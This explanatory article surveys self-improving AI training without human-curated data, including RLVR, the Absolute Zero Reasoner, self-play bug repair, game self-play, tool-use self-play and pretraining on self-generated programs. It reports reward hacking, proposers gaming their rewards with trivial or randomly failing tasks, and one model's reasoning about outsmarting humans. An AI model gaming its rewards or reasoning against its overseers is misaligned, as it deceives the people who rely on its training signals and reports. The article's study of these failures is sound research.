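# Can AI systems learn and improve without human-curated data?

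## What learning without human-curated data means

Learning without human-curated data means training an AI system on questions, answers, demonstrations or grades that no person wrote or selected for the purpose. Game-playing programs learned this way in the 2010s by playing millions of games against themselves. Researchers have since tried to apply the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which usually depend on people at several stages of training.

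Part of the motive for learning without human-curated data is that expert annotation is expensive and hard to scale, as Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. They add that once a model matches its supervisors in some field, it may learn little from their feedback about how to improve. A model that could write its own exercises and mark its own work would avoid both limits. But with no outside check on its marking, it could keep practising and only become more fluent in the same mistakes.

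### The training pipeline

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, engineers set these probabilities by running an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, through a neural network and adjusting its weights (internal numbers) to make the actual next token more probable. The training minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens), which is large when the network gave the actual next token a low probability. Nobody grades the predictions at this stage, because the text already contains the correct next token. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

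Supervised fine-tuning gives it that habit. The training rule stays the same, but the text is now a smaller set of demonstrations, each with a question, a worked chain of reasoning and an answer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Absolute Zero* that human experts or a stronger model must supply the demonstrations, and a frontier laboratory has no stronger model to use.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own answers instead of by imitating examples. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the version based on preferences, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would pick and then does the scoring. A language model can also make the comparisons in place of people. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes a reward model for helpfulness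 that learned from 66,000 pairs of answers, each judged four times by another language model, DeepSeek-V3.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no reward model, only questions with known answers. The model writes whatever reasoning it likes, and a program compares the final answer with the key or runs the submitted code against test cases. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company's purest trial of the method, the training algorithm drew 16 answers to each question and gave answer *i* the score

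A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards),

where r_i is that answer's own reward. Answers above the group's average become more probable and answers below it less so.

Developers usually combine these stages in sequence. The full R1 model was trained on a few thousand demonstrations, then with RLVR, then through another round of fine-tuning, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts at about 800,000 examples. A last reinforcement stage ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400. DeepSeek-AI found that longer training against the preference model could lead to reward hacking, in which answers score higher without being better.

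### Propose, solve, verify, update

A self-improvement loop turns reinforcement learning into a cycle that can feed itself:

1. A proposer produces a task, for example "what does this short program return for the input 7?"
2. A solver attempts the task, usually several times.
3. A verifier judges the attempts, here by running the program.
4. The training algorithm shifts the weights towards the attempts that passed, and the next round starts from the changed model.

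A single model may play all three roles, and something other than a model, such as a Python interpreter, may also play a role. The prefix "self" suggests more independence than Yang and colleagues' definition requires. Under that definition, the loop must run without continuing human annotation or correction, but it may use outside teachers, critics and verifiers.

So a claim that a system learns from "zero data" needs an inventory. People can enter at any of these points:

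- the pretraining corpus, which people mostly wrote and engineers filtered;
- the questions;
- the answers, whether as a bare key or as full demonstrations;
- the verifier, since someone writes the comparison program, the test cases or the rules of the game;
- the reward rule, which turns a verdict into a number (for R1-Zero, a reward for correctness plus an equally weighted one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the prescribed places);
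- the hyperparameters, meaning settings that the training does not adjust for itself, such as the learning rate or the longest permitted answer;
- the decision to stop, and with it the choice of which version to keep.

Some less visible human contributions matter a good deal. At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, the engineers raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and DeepSeek-AI credits that change with a jump in both accuracy and answer length. This was a human decision, though it added no human-curated data. People also wrote the pretraining corpus, though mostly for one another and not for any training run. "Zero data" in a paper's title often means zero data after pretraining.

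### A scale of autonomy

Methods can be ranked roughly by how many of the entries they do without. The Self-Taught Reasoner, introduced in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), ranks low. People supply questions and answers, and the model writes the reasoning in between. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also works from supplied questions and answers but sees no worked examples. The Absolute Zero Reasoner (Zhao and colleagues) writes its own questions too, but it starts from a pretrained model. AlphaZero, the board-game program in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), starts from random weights and sees no human games. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), at the far end of the scale, trains a language model on the outputs of programs that a second model writes, and both models start from random weights.

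| System | Starting weights | Source of the tasks | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | pretrained | people, or a script for sums | answer key |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | pretrained | existing problem sets | answer key and test cases |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | pretrained | the model | running the code |
| AlphaZero | random | games against itself | rules of the game |
| *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* | random | a generator model | output of a fixed universal computer |

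STaR began with about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, wrote reasoning and an answer for every question. Zelikman and colleagues kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model until performance levelled off. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times as large. The model learns nothing from questions it cannot answer, so the basic loop halts once it stops solving new ones. To get past this point, the researchers relied more heavily on the known answers. They showed the model the correct answer as a hint, let it reason towards that answer, and then trained it on the reasoning as if there had been no hint.

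R1-Zero did without the ten examples. It was prompted to give its reasoning and then an answer, with no advice about how to reason. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its own steps, although nobody had shown it how to do this in fine-tuning. The base model's corpus and the answer keys still came from people.

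AlphaZero is harder to classify. Its network takes a board position and estimates the final result and a probability for each move. Before each move in training, a search runs 800 simulations, using those estimates to explore promising lines and revise the move probabilities. The game ends with a score of −1, 0 or +1 under the rules, and the network then trains to predict that score and match the search's move probabilities. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and, once fully trained, lost none of their 100 games. Stockfish was a champion program built on decades of human chess knowledge.

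AlphaZero trained without human games, but Silver and colleagues list what people did provide. It had perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate moves and to end and score games. People also designed the encoding of boards and moves, scaled the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves, and capped the length of chess and shogi games, scoring those that reached the cap as draws. MuZero, a 2019 successor from the same company, learned its own model of how a game unfolds instead of receiving the rules, but it still needed the game environment to supply the result.

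AlphaZero is far more autonomous than R1-Zero if autonomy is measured by how little human-curated data a system uses. But AlphaZero also had a short, complete and infallible rulebook, which no language model has for questions in general. The amount of human-curated data a system uses doesn't show how well it can detect its own errors.

### Autonomous loops and closed loops

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) distinguishes a system's independence from human labour from its isolation from evidence. An autonomous loop runs without people but may take signals from anywhere, such as a laboratory instrument, a database or a test suite. In a strictly closed loop, every judgement comes from the model being trained. The paper locates the problem with closed loops in the loss of any independent source of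 correction, rather than in the absence of humans.

Their examples are all autonomous, meaning they run without people, and open, meaning they have an outside check. An outside check is a test whose result does not depend on the model's own beliefs. A chess program can generate all of its games, but the rules determine who won. A theorem prover can invent both the conjecture and the proof, but a proof checker will still reject an invalid step, however confident the prover is. For a program that rewrites code to run faster, the check is a timer. A system can also be closed without being autonomous. Engineers can watch a run day and night, tune its settings and choose when to end it, but the loop is still closed if the model alone grades the answers.

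An answer key is also an outside check, so R1-Zero's loop was open. An outside check doesn't have to come from humans. Replacing the key with a code executor removes a human input but keeps the loop open, whereas replacing it with the model's own opinion closes the loop. Zenil and colleagues observe that a large body of real text may correct a model very little if the model already represents what is in it, whereas one failed experiment can correct a lot.

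Some training loops are only partly closed. DeepSeek-V3 judged answers for R1's helpfulness training, so the judge was not the model being trained. But both models were trained from the same base model and could easily have inherited the same errors from it.

The literature uses "closed" and "open" loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, grades systems by who validates the improvement. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each change. In a human-on-the-loop system, an automatic signal drives the changes and people audit the outcomes. In a closed-loop system, no person reviews anything. The survey places nearly all the work in the middle grade. It would class a system as closed if the system tested its changes by experiment and applied them without human review, but in the strict sense that system is open, because the experiments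 can prove it wrong. Yang and colleagues use "closed-loop" in a still weaker sense, to mean that the stages of training feed one another in a cycle.

### The argument that closed loops stall

The case against unlimited self-teaching has four premises:

1. Improvement needs a signal that separates better outputs from worse ones.
2. A model's own judgement supplies only a limited amount of that signal, because judge and author share errors.
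3. The rest must come from an outside check or from an accurate world model, a model that predicts what state follows from a given state and action.
4. Current systems have such checks and world models only in some domains.

In other cases, according to this argument, the model stops improving by any standard independent of itself, although further rounds of the loop may still change it.

It is nearly a truism that learning needs a signal that separates better outputs from worse ones, and the formula for R1-Zero's training shows why. If all 16 answers to a question earn the same reward, whether all are right or all are wrong, each reward equals the mean, the numerator is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. Zenil and colleagues make the same point about imitation. A successor trained only to reproduce its predecessor's outputs scores best when it is identical to the predecessor.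 Sampling noise may change the successor, but nothing makes that change an improvement.

The point about shared errors is more contestable. A model with the wrong date for a treaty will write that date and may well approve it on review. More generally, according to Chen and colleagues, a generator and judge that share weights have correlated biases, and rewards tied to confidence favour the mistakes the model is most confident about. Still, the word in the premise is "limited", not "none". Confirming that 7 divides 1,001 is easier than finding a factor of 1,001 from scratch, so a model may sometimes judge better than it writes, though how much better, and on which tasks, needs to be measured.

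AlphaZero had both of the sources that the argument allows for the remaining signal. The rules determined who had won, and they also gave the search an accurate world model by specifying exactly which position each candidate move would produce. A system that has to learn its world model needs something to correct that model. A critic could also say that the premise leaves sources out. Two models that make different errors might catch each other's, and a longer search can bring out consequences of what a system already knows. Zenil and colleagues accept that extra computation can make more of the information in fixed data usable, but deny that it adds information about the world.

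The claim about domains is empirical and could become outdated. Games, formal proofs and much of programming have dependable checks, while Chen and colleagues name creative writing, dialogue and research taste as areas with no checkable signal. More areas can become checkable as people build new checkers and as AI agents take on research and run their own experiments. According to Zenil and colleagues, this may not be enough for open-ended improvement, because the evaluator has to improve along with the system, and a fixed score like the result of a chess game defines only a bounded task.

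Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion also assumes that skill gained in domains with checks does not carry over to domains without them. Zhao and colleagues trained their system only on coding tasks and report higher scores in mathematics, where its answers were never checked during that training. If this carry-over is large and extends well beyond closely related subjects, a loop could keep improving a system in a domain that has no check of its own.

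## Models that set and solve their own problems

Zhao and colleagues trained one language model, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), to write coding exercises and solve them, and its gains carried over to mathematics. A Python interpreter runs the code to work out the correct answer to each exercise. AZR has no opponent to make the task hard, as there is in chess self-play, so the model also has to come up with problems worth solving. The rules of Python don't determine which problems those are.

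### How the Absolute Zero Reasoner makes a task

Every exercise starts as a triplet (p, i, o) of a program p, an input i, and the output o = p(i). Hiding one part turns the triplet into a question.

Take the short program sorted(set(x)), which drops repeated items from a list and puts the rest in order, and give it the input [3, 1, 3]. The interpreter returns [1, 3], and the triplet is complete. It can now become any of three tasks:

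- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. Only [1, 3] is correct.
- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output and has to find an input that fits. The verifier runs the program on whatever the solver suggests, so [1, 3] or [3, 3, 1] is as good an answer as the original [3, 1, 3].
- In induction, the solver has to write the program. The proposer takes a stored program and adds several new inputs and a short message about what the program does, and the interpreter computes the outputs. The solver sees the message and half of the pairs, perhaps [2, 2] → [2] and [5, 4, 5] → [4, 5]. Its program must also give the right outputs for the hidden half, which defeats a program that merely lists the visible answers.

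For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, which must pass three checks to make a valid task. The program must run and return something. It must not use certain Python modules, such as those that could interfere with the machine or that supply random numbers or the time of day. It must also give the same output when the interpreter runs it a second time, since a program with varying outputs has no single correct answer.

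Valid tasks are stored in buffers, one for each task type. Zhao and colleagues started with only one program, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and they note that the base model could have started without it. Before training, the base model fills the buffers with its own starter tasks. During training, the proposer's prompt contains six randomly chosen triplets from the buffers and an instruction to write something different. Stored tasks also fill out any training batch that has too few valid new ones. A valid task stays in the buffer even if it earned the proposer no reward, so easy tasks accumulate alongside useful ones.

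### The learnability reward

The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training adds a penalty for bad formatting, so that a wrong but readable answer scores −0.5 and an unreadable one −1.

The proposer's reward depends on how the solver does. The solver makes eight attempts at a proposed task, and if s is the share that succeed, the proposer earns

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

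Suppose the task is to find an input for which sorted(set(x)) returns [1, 3]. If the solver fails or succeeds in all eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0 because, as in R1-Zero's training, the model learns nothing when every attempt has the same result. If the solver succeeds twice, s is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75. Zhao and colleagues describe the rule as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty, but the highest reward, 0.875, is for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts.

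Chance pulls the proposer back from that extreme, because a task so hard that the solver usually gets it right once in eight will often produce no successes at all. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the proposer's expected reward is

1 − p − (1 − p)^8.

The last term is the probability that all eight attempts fail, in which case the proposer receives 0 instead of the full point that 1 − s would give. The expression peaks at p ≈ 0.26, so the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, analysed a rescaled version of the same reward and put the best solve rate at around 0.2.

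The same model proposes and solves the tasks, and both rewards update its weights. To keep the rewards comparable, the training algorithm standardises each one using a separate mean and standard deviation for each of the six combinations of role and task type. A reward of 0.75 for proposing an abduction task therefore counts as good or bad relative to the usual reward for proposing abduction tasks.

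The interpreter therefore gives AZR an outside check on answers such as [1, 3], but AZR has no outside check on its choice of tasks. It scores how useful a task is from the solver's own success rate.

### Results

Zhao and colleagues tested AZR on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which it had trained on, and averaged the two subject scores. In their best-known result, the average for Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a seven-billion-parameter coding model, rose from 40.2 to 50.4 after AZR training. Its code score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 and its mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1. They also compared AZR with models that learned from curated questions. The best of these, Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on 57,000 mathematics and science problems and averaged 48.6, or 1.8 points below AZR.

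That comparison is uneven, though, because Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B rather than the coding version. When AZR started from the general model, it scored 46.8, which is 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero. That was about level with the developer's own instruction-tuned version of the model (46.7), which was trained on a million demonstrations and 150,000 reinforcement learning examples. When AZR started from the coding model, it beat the best AceCoder model with the same starting point, which was trained on 22,000 curated coding problems and averaged 44.3. Whether self-set tasks beat curated ones seems to depend on the starting model.

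| Starting model | Average before | Average after | Change in code | Change in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | +3.7 | +7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | +5.0 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | +3.6 | +22.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B (general) | 39.8 | 46.8 | +3.2 | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | +3.1 | +3.4 |

Larger coding models gained more overall, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the method will scale, but the extra gain came entirely from mathematics. In code, the subject AZR practises, the 14B model gained slightly less than the 3B one. The coding models also began with weak mathematics scores, below the general 7B model's 27.5, so part of the gain may be existing ability that training brought out.

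AZR improved the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 by 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points gained with SimpleRL, which trained the same model on 8,500 curated mathematics problems.

The transfer to mathematics looks real, though a little weaker than the headline comparison suggests. Zhao and colleagues report that six models trained on curated coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics, against 10.9 and 15.2 for the two 7B versions of AZR. But four of the six started from instruction-tuned versions, which were already much better at mathematics and had less to gain. Among the models that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, the largest gain was 4.6 points, still less than a third of AZR's 15.2.

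Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using the general 7B model. The average fell by 3.0 points without induction tasks, and by the same amount when the proposer no longer saw past examples. It fell by only 1.4 points when they prompted the current model for tasks without training it as a proposer. Most of the benefit therefore comes from practising varied tasks with reliable answers, and doesn't need the learnability reward.

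### What people still supplied

The largest human contribution is the base model, which could write a valid Python program from the start because it was trained on human text and code. People also built the interpreter, the test for whether two answers are equal and the list of forbidden modules. They chose the three task types, wrote the prompts for creative and challenging exercises, and set the reward rule. Under Yang and colleagues' classification of training data sources, AZR combines synthetic generation, because the model generates the programs, with interaction with an environment, because running the programs produces the outputs.

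The researchers' own trial and error is easier to overlook. They tried a fourth task type (predicting which error a faulty program would raise), rewards for complexity and diversity, and four ways of adding the rewards together. When they deleted comments from the proposed programs to make the solver's task harder, performance dropped significantly, apparently because the comments had given the solver useful hints from the proposer. Removing global variables that sometimes gave the answer away also hurt performance, so they kept those variables in. People made each of these decisions by comparing versions of the loop and keeping the one that improved the model more.

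One of the abandoned experiments supports the case for self-set tasks. Zhao and colleagues filled the starting buffer with programs from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises for people. The model's coding scores started higher but levelled off at roughly the same point as without these programs, and its mathematics scores were lower. At least in this set-up, a lack of human exercises did not limit the model.

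During training, a Llama-based version of AZR produced a chain of reasoning about how to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This single passage is not evidence of a plan, but an interpreter that checks only final answers would never flag it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a loop without human-curated tasks still needs human oversight.

### Drift towards trivial tasks

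A program can pass every validity check and still be useless as an exercise. Zhao and colleagues found this when they asked the proposer to build new programs out of old ones. They hoped that a new program f(g(x)), built on an earlier program g, would be harder than g. Often the model wrote an f that returned g(x) unchanged. The result used g, ran without errors and gave the same output every time, but it was no harder than g. They dropped the idea, though they suggest that a stricter rule could penalise the shortcut.

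In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) see this as a general weakness of self-play. In small experiments with AZR's three task types, they estimated how much a model could learn from the proposed tasks. They trained a model on the tasks and added up how much worse it predicted each piece of text on first reading than after training. The total is small for trivial text, which the model predicts well from the start, and for random text, which it never learns to predict. It is large only when the text has structure that the model can learn.

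If self-play kept producing better lessons, this total should rise from one round to the next. In Liu, Qi and colleagues' runs, it swung up and down, the solver got worse, and the proposer's problems collapsed into a few patterns. In a separate test, the solver could learn much more from induction tasks than from the other two types, which fits the drop in AZR's scores without them. Liu, Qi and colleagues call the experiments diagnostic, and the solver's decline is hard to reconcile with the benchmark gains that Zhao and colleagues report from a full-scale run. Liu, Qi and colleagues also point to early peaks followed by decline in two related systems: R-Zero, which takes the solver's majority answer as correct, and Dr. Zero, which trains search agents.

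Wei and colleagues explain why a proposer might get stuck even if its reward works as intended. Suppose the solver struggles with long multiplication. The proposer can set only multiplication problems, adding digits as the solver improves to keep the success rate at the level that earns the highest reward. The solver can't keep improving on ever longer problems, so learning eventually stops while the proposer still receives the maximum reward. Wei and colleagues call this the tunnel-vision challenger and say that it applies to AZR. The learnability reward measures the difficulty of one task at a time, so a proposer can satisfy it without varying the kind of task it sets.

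### Planting and repairing bugs

Self-play SWE-RL (SSR) sets its tasks inside real software projects. One model, the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, both sets and solves the tasks, using a command line and an editor. It receives a project's source code in a sealed container, with the necessary libraries installed but without bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

As proposer, the model explores the project and works out how to run its tests. It then damages the code, and deletes or weakens some of the tests so that the damage no longer shows. A series of automatic checks establishes that the bug is genuine:

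1. The chosen tests pass on the original code.
2. A minimum number of them fail once the bug is in place.
3. Some of the failures disappear when the weakened tests replace the originals.
4. Every damaged file contributes to the bug. The system restores the files one at a time and rejects the task if restoring any of them repairs no failing test.

The solver then gets the broken project, along with the removed test code as a specification of how the project should behave. It earns +1 if its repair passes all the tests and −1 if not. The system restores the original test files before the final run, so the solver gains nothing by tampering with them. The code left by a failed repair can become a new bug, much as programmers introduce faults while trying to fix something else.

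The proposer's reward is −1 for an invalid bug, −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs, and 1 − 1.8s for any other bug, where s is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed. For valid bugs, this is AZR's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8.

Over 150 training steps, SSR improved on its starting model by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the more complex SWE-Bench Pro. To compare this with training on human data, Wei and colleagues trained the same model in the same containers with the same settings, but gave it issue descriptions that people had written or selected, along with the matching tests and the commands to run them. SSR stayed ahead of this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training. This comparison is fairer than AZR's because both runs began from the same model. The standard error on SWE-bench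 Verified is about 2%, so a narrow lead at any single point would mean little, but the gain over the starting model is much larger than the error. SSR's training also transferred to some extent, since the benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary English and SSR had trained only on test code.

This approach still depends on human work, because developers wrote the projects and the tests that define a correct repair, though not to train a model. Wei and colleagues use this material deliberately. They argue that a person who could interact only with a Python interpreter might master every detail of Python but would never learn what real codebases contain. SPICE bases its questions on documents for a similar reason.

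The proposer's instructions mattered more than its reward. When the prompt asked only for bugs, the model made trivial one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1, and the solver learned least from them. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing those removals with reversals of past changes from the project's history worked best. But the results barely changed when Wei and colleagues rewarded the proposer for any valid bug instead of using the solver's success rate. They suspect that the success rate, a single noisy number, carries too little information about what makes a bug instructive. AZR performed only slightly worse with an untrained proposer, which also suggests that the proposer's reward has little effect.

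A steady supply of new tasks helped. A solver that trained only on a fixed stock of bugs from earlier self-play runs did worse than the full system, and a model that trained only on planting bugs got worse at fixing them.

This much freedom also lets the proposer cheat. It could plant a function that fails at random three times out of four, then scramble the codebase until nobody could find it. Every repair would pass about a quarter of the time whatever the solver did, and the proposer would get close to its maximum reward for a task that teaches nothing. A ban on randomness wouldn't help much, because the function could compute a random-looking number from the text of the code. Wei and colleagues present this as a theoretical possibility, not something SSR did. They advise stopping well short of optimal play by anchoring the proposer in large and varied real data and keeping it close to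 its original instructions.

### Learning from games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player can make the game harder for its opponent only by playing better. Training on such games needs no proposer to set problems, which removes the proposer's opportunities to cheat. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three such games: TicTacToe, Kuhn Poker (a three-card version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. As with AlphaZero, the rules determine whether each finished game scores −1, 0 or +1.

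Playing both sides creates a statistical problem. In TicTacToe the first player has an advantage, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of good play. SPIRAL keeps a running average b of the results for each game and each seat, and updates it after every game with result R:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R,

where α sets how slowly the average changes. The training signal is R − b, the amount by which the result beat expectations for that seat. Without this correction, the models gave up reasoning after about 200 steps and produced empty traces before their moves.

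The models also improved on tasks other than the games. On eight reasoning benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from an average of 34.0 to 44.5 and Qwen3-8B-Base from 39.5 to 49.6. Octothinker-8B-Base gained 8.0 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.0, another modest result for a Llama model. All of these gains are measured against the same model before training.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also compared self-play with imitation. When they fine-tuned the 4B model on 25,000 expert game records, it averaged 39.7, compared with 44.5 from self-play. The expert was Qwen3-32B, a larger language model, so the result shows that self-play worked better than copying a stronger model, but not that it works better than learning from people. Training on Kuhn Poker alone brought the 4B model to 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point.

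Poker may help the models with mathematics because both use some of the same reasoning habits. Liu, Yu and colleagues found examples in the models' reasoning on both, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values. They chose these examples after the fact, so the explanation is plausible but not established. People designed all three games, and SPIRAL has no way to create new ones once the model has learned what it can from them.

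### Agents that use tools

Many practical tasks have no rulebook or interpreter that can supply the right answer. A model that books flights, for example, has to turn a request in English into a tool call, a structured message containing a function's name and arguments. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this on tasks the models wrote themselves. The proposer writes the user's request, a list of available tools, and the reference call that counts as correct. Because the proposer also invents the tools, the reference call can't be checked by running it.

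Instead of an interpreter, Tool-R0 uses a program that checks the form of each task. The tool in the reference call has to be on the menu, the call has to include every required argument, and the values have to appear in the request. A reference call that swapped the departure city and the destination would pass these checks. To catch such mistakes, the system has the current solver rate how well the parts of the task fit together, and keeps only tasks on which the solver's repeated attempts agree with the reference. Because it relies on its own solver for this, Tool-R0 is much closer to a closed loop than AZR. The solver may well make the same mistakes as the proposer, since both began as copies of the same model.

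Because Tool-R0's check is weaker, repeated failure is harder to interpret. When AZR's solver fails all eight attempts, the task is too hard, because the interpreter's answer is certainly right. When Tool-R0's solver fails every attempt, the reference answer may be wrong, and the proposer earns no difficulty reward. It earns the full difficulty reward when the solver agrees with the reference 25% to 75% of the time, and the reward falls gradually outside that range.

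Despite this, Tool-R0 raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average score on five tool-calling benchmarks from 24.9 to 47.8. Acikgoz and colleagues also trained that model on each of four existing curated datasets, of 4,000 to 210,000 examples, and the best average was 46.1. Tool-R0's lead comes largely from one benchmark, Seal-Tools, where it scored 83.0 and the best curated dataset 72.8. On each of the other four benchmarks, at least one of the curated datasets did better. The starting models had also already been instruction-tuned, so "zero data" here doesn't count the data used in pretraining or in that earlier round of fine-tuning.

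The smaller models gained more than the larger ones, the opposite of the pattern in AZR. The 0.5B model gained about 15 points and the 1.5B model 23, while the two 3B models, one Qwen and one Llama, gained between 4 and 5. When the researchers extended training from three rounds to five, the smaller models peaked at around the third round and then levelled off or declined, while the 3B model kept improving slowly.

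In Tool-R0, making the proposer and solver share one set of weights, as they do in AZR and SSR, lowered the average by 17.4 points. Acikgoz and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicting updates, because one role has to explore widely while the other has to be exact. Training the proposer also mattered more in Tool-R0 than in AZR or SSR. Freezing the proposer lowered Tool-R0's average by 6.2 points, and removing its difficulty reward lowered it by 4.3. In AZR, leaving the proposer untrained lowered performance by only 1.4 points, and in SSR, the success-rate feedback made almost no difference. One possible reason is that Tool-R0's difficulty reward also discourages broken tasks, which AZR and SSR catch by running code.

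Combining self-play with curated data can also help. A model trained with three rounds of self-play and then fine-tuned on ToolACE, one of the four curated datasets, did better than models trained with either method alone.

Search agents, which look things up before answering, raise a different difficulty. In Search Self-Play, an early system, the proposer picks an answer from a prepared list, then searches for evidence and writes a question that leads to that answer. Dr. Zero does away with the list and rewards its proposer according to the solver's success rate. *SearchMaster* (2026) argues that a success rate cannot show whether a question requires real searching. A solver might fail three times out of four both on a question that takes five linked searches and on one that takes a single lookup of an obscure fact. The learnability reward would be the same for both, although only the five-step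 question gives the agent practice in research. *SearchMaster* therefore makes evidence gathering, task difficulty and the balance of tool use separate requirements in the loop.

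## Training from random weights on self-generated data

AZR, SSR and Tool-R0 all start from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev, Li and colleagues remove that text too and train two small networks from random weights. The generator writes short computer programs, and the learner predicts the bytes that those programs print. Neither network trains on any real text, image or recording. The researchers then test whether the learner has become better at predicting real data.

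### Random programs as training data

A model can't learn anything from a string of random characters, because no part of it helps to predict the rest. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passed such strings through neural networks with random weights. The output was still arbitrary, but some characters and patterns now recurred, so the start of a string helped to predict the end. Models trained only on this output predicted real data better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Computation can add patterns for a model to learn, although, as Bloem acknowledges, it can't add information in the technical sense.

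In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) took their training data from programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any computation given enough time and memory. Cowsik and colleagues use a similar machine. Its memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Eight instructions move between cells, add or subtract one, mark the start and end of a loop, read a random byte and print a byte. For example, `+[.++]` adds one to an empty cell, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds two, producing 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Any string of instructions runs without an error, which helps because a generator with random weights begins by writing gibberish.

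Each round of training has three steps:

1. The generator writes a batch of programs. The system adds some programs from earlier rounds and some slightly edited copies of programs that earned high rewards.
2. The machine runs every program and records the bytes it prints.
3. The learner takes one training step on predicting those bytes, and the generator takes one step towards the programs that earned the most reward.

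The learner uses the same training rule as ordinary pretraining. The machine determines the correct next byte, so every prediction is checked against something outside the two models. But, as in AZR, nothing outside the models checks whether the tasks are worth learning from.

### Rewarding learning progress

The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict. But a program that reads random bytes and prints them forever would earn the generator a high reward, because the learner could never do better than 8 bits per byte, the loss from guessing evenly among 256 values. SSR's proposer could exploit a similar weakness by planting a function that fails at random.

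The generator's reward therefore depends on what the learner has recently managed to learn. For a program that prints the sequence y, the reward is

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|.

L(y) is the learner's average loss on the sequence, and the gradient ∇L(y) lists how much that loss would change if each weight rose slightly. θ_now holds the learner's current weights, and θ_past holds the weights it had after half as many rounds. P scales each weight's movement by the step size the training algorithm currently uses for it. The formula multiplies the gradient by the scaled movement, weight by weight, and adds up the results.

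Suppose the learner had two weights, and only the first had moved since the halfway point. Only sequences whose loss depends on the first weight would earn a reward. In a real network, a sequence the learner has already mastered has a gradient close to zero, so it earns little. Random bytes produce a gradient, but it points in a different direction for each sequence, so it shouldn't line up with weight changes that have built up over many rounds. The reward is high when a sequence extends a pattern the learner has partly learned.

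More than one formula fits this intuition, and Cowsik and colleagues say they chose theirs after trying several at small scale. With one-million-parameter models, their formula gave a loss of 5.34 bits per byte on web text. Measuring the learner's movement over only the last round gave 6.39, and rewarding the actual drop in loss gave 7.40, although some runs in both tests went badly wrong. Shuffling the rewards among the programs gave 5.96. Dropping the absolute value lowered the loss on text to 5.06 but made most other results slightly worse.

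### How well the learner predicts real data

After training, the learner predicts real files one byte at a time with its weights fixed. The table gives losses in bits per byte for the one-million-parameter models, each computed from the averaged predictions of four separately trained copies. Lower is better, and assigning equal probability to every possible byte gives a loss of 8.

| Data | Trained on random programs | Trained by self-play |
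|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.16 |
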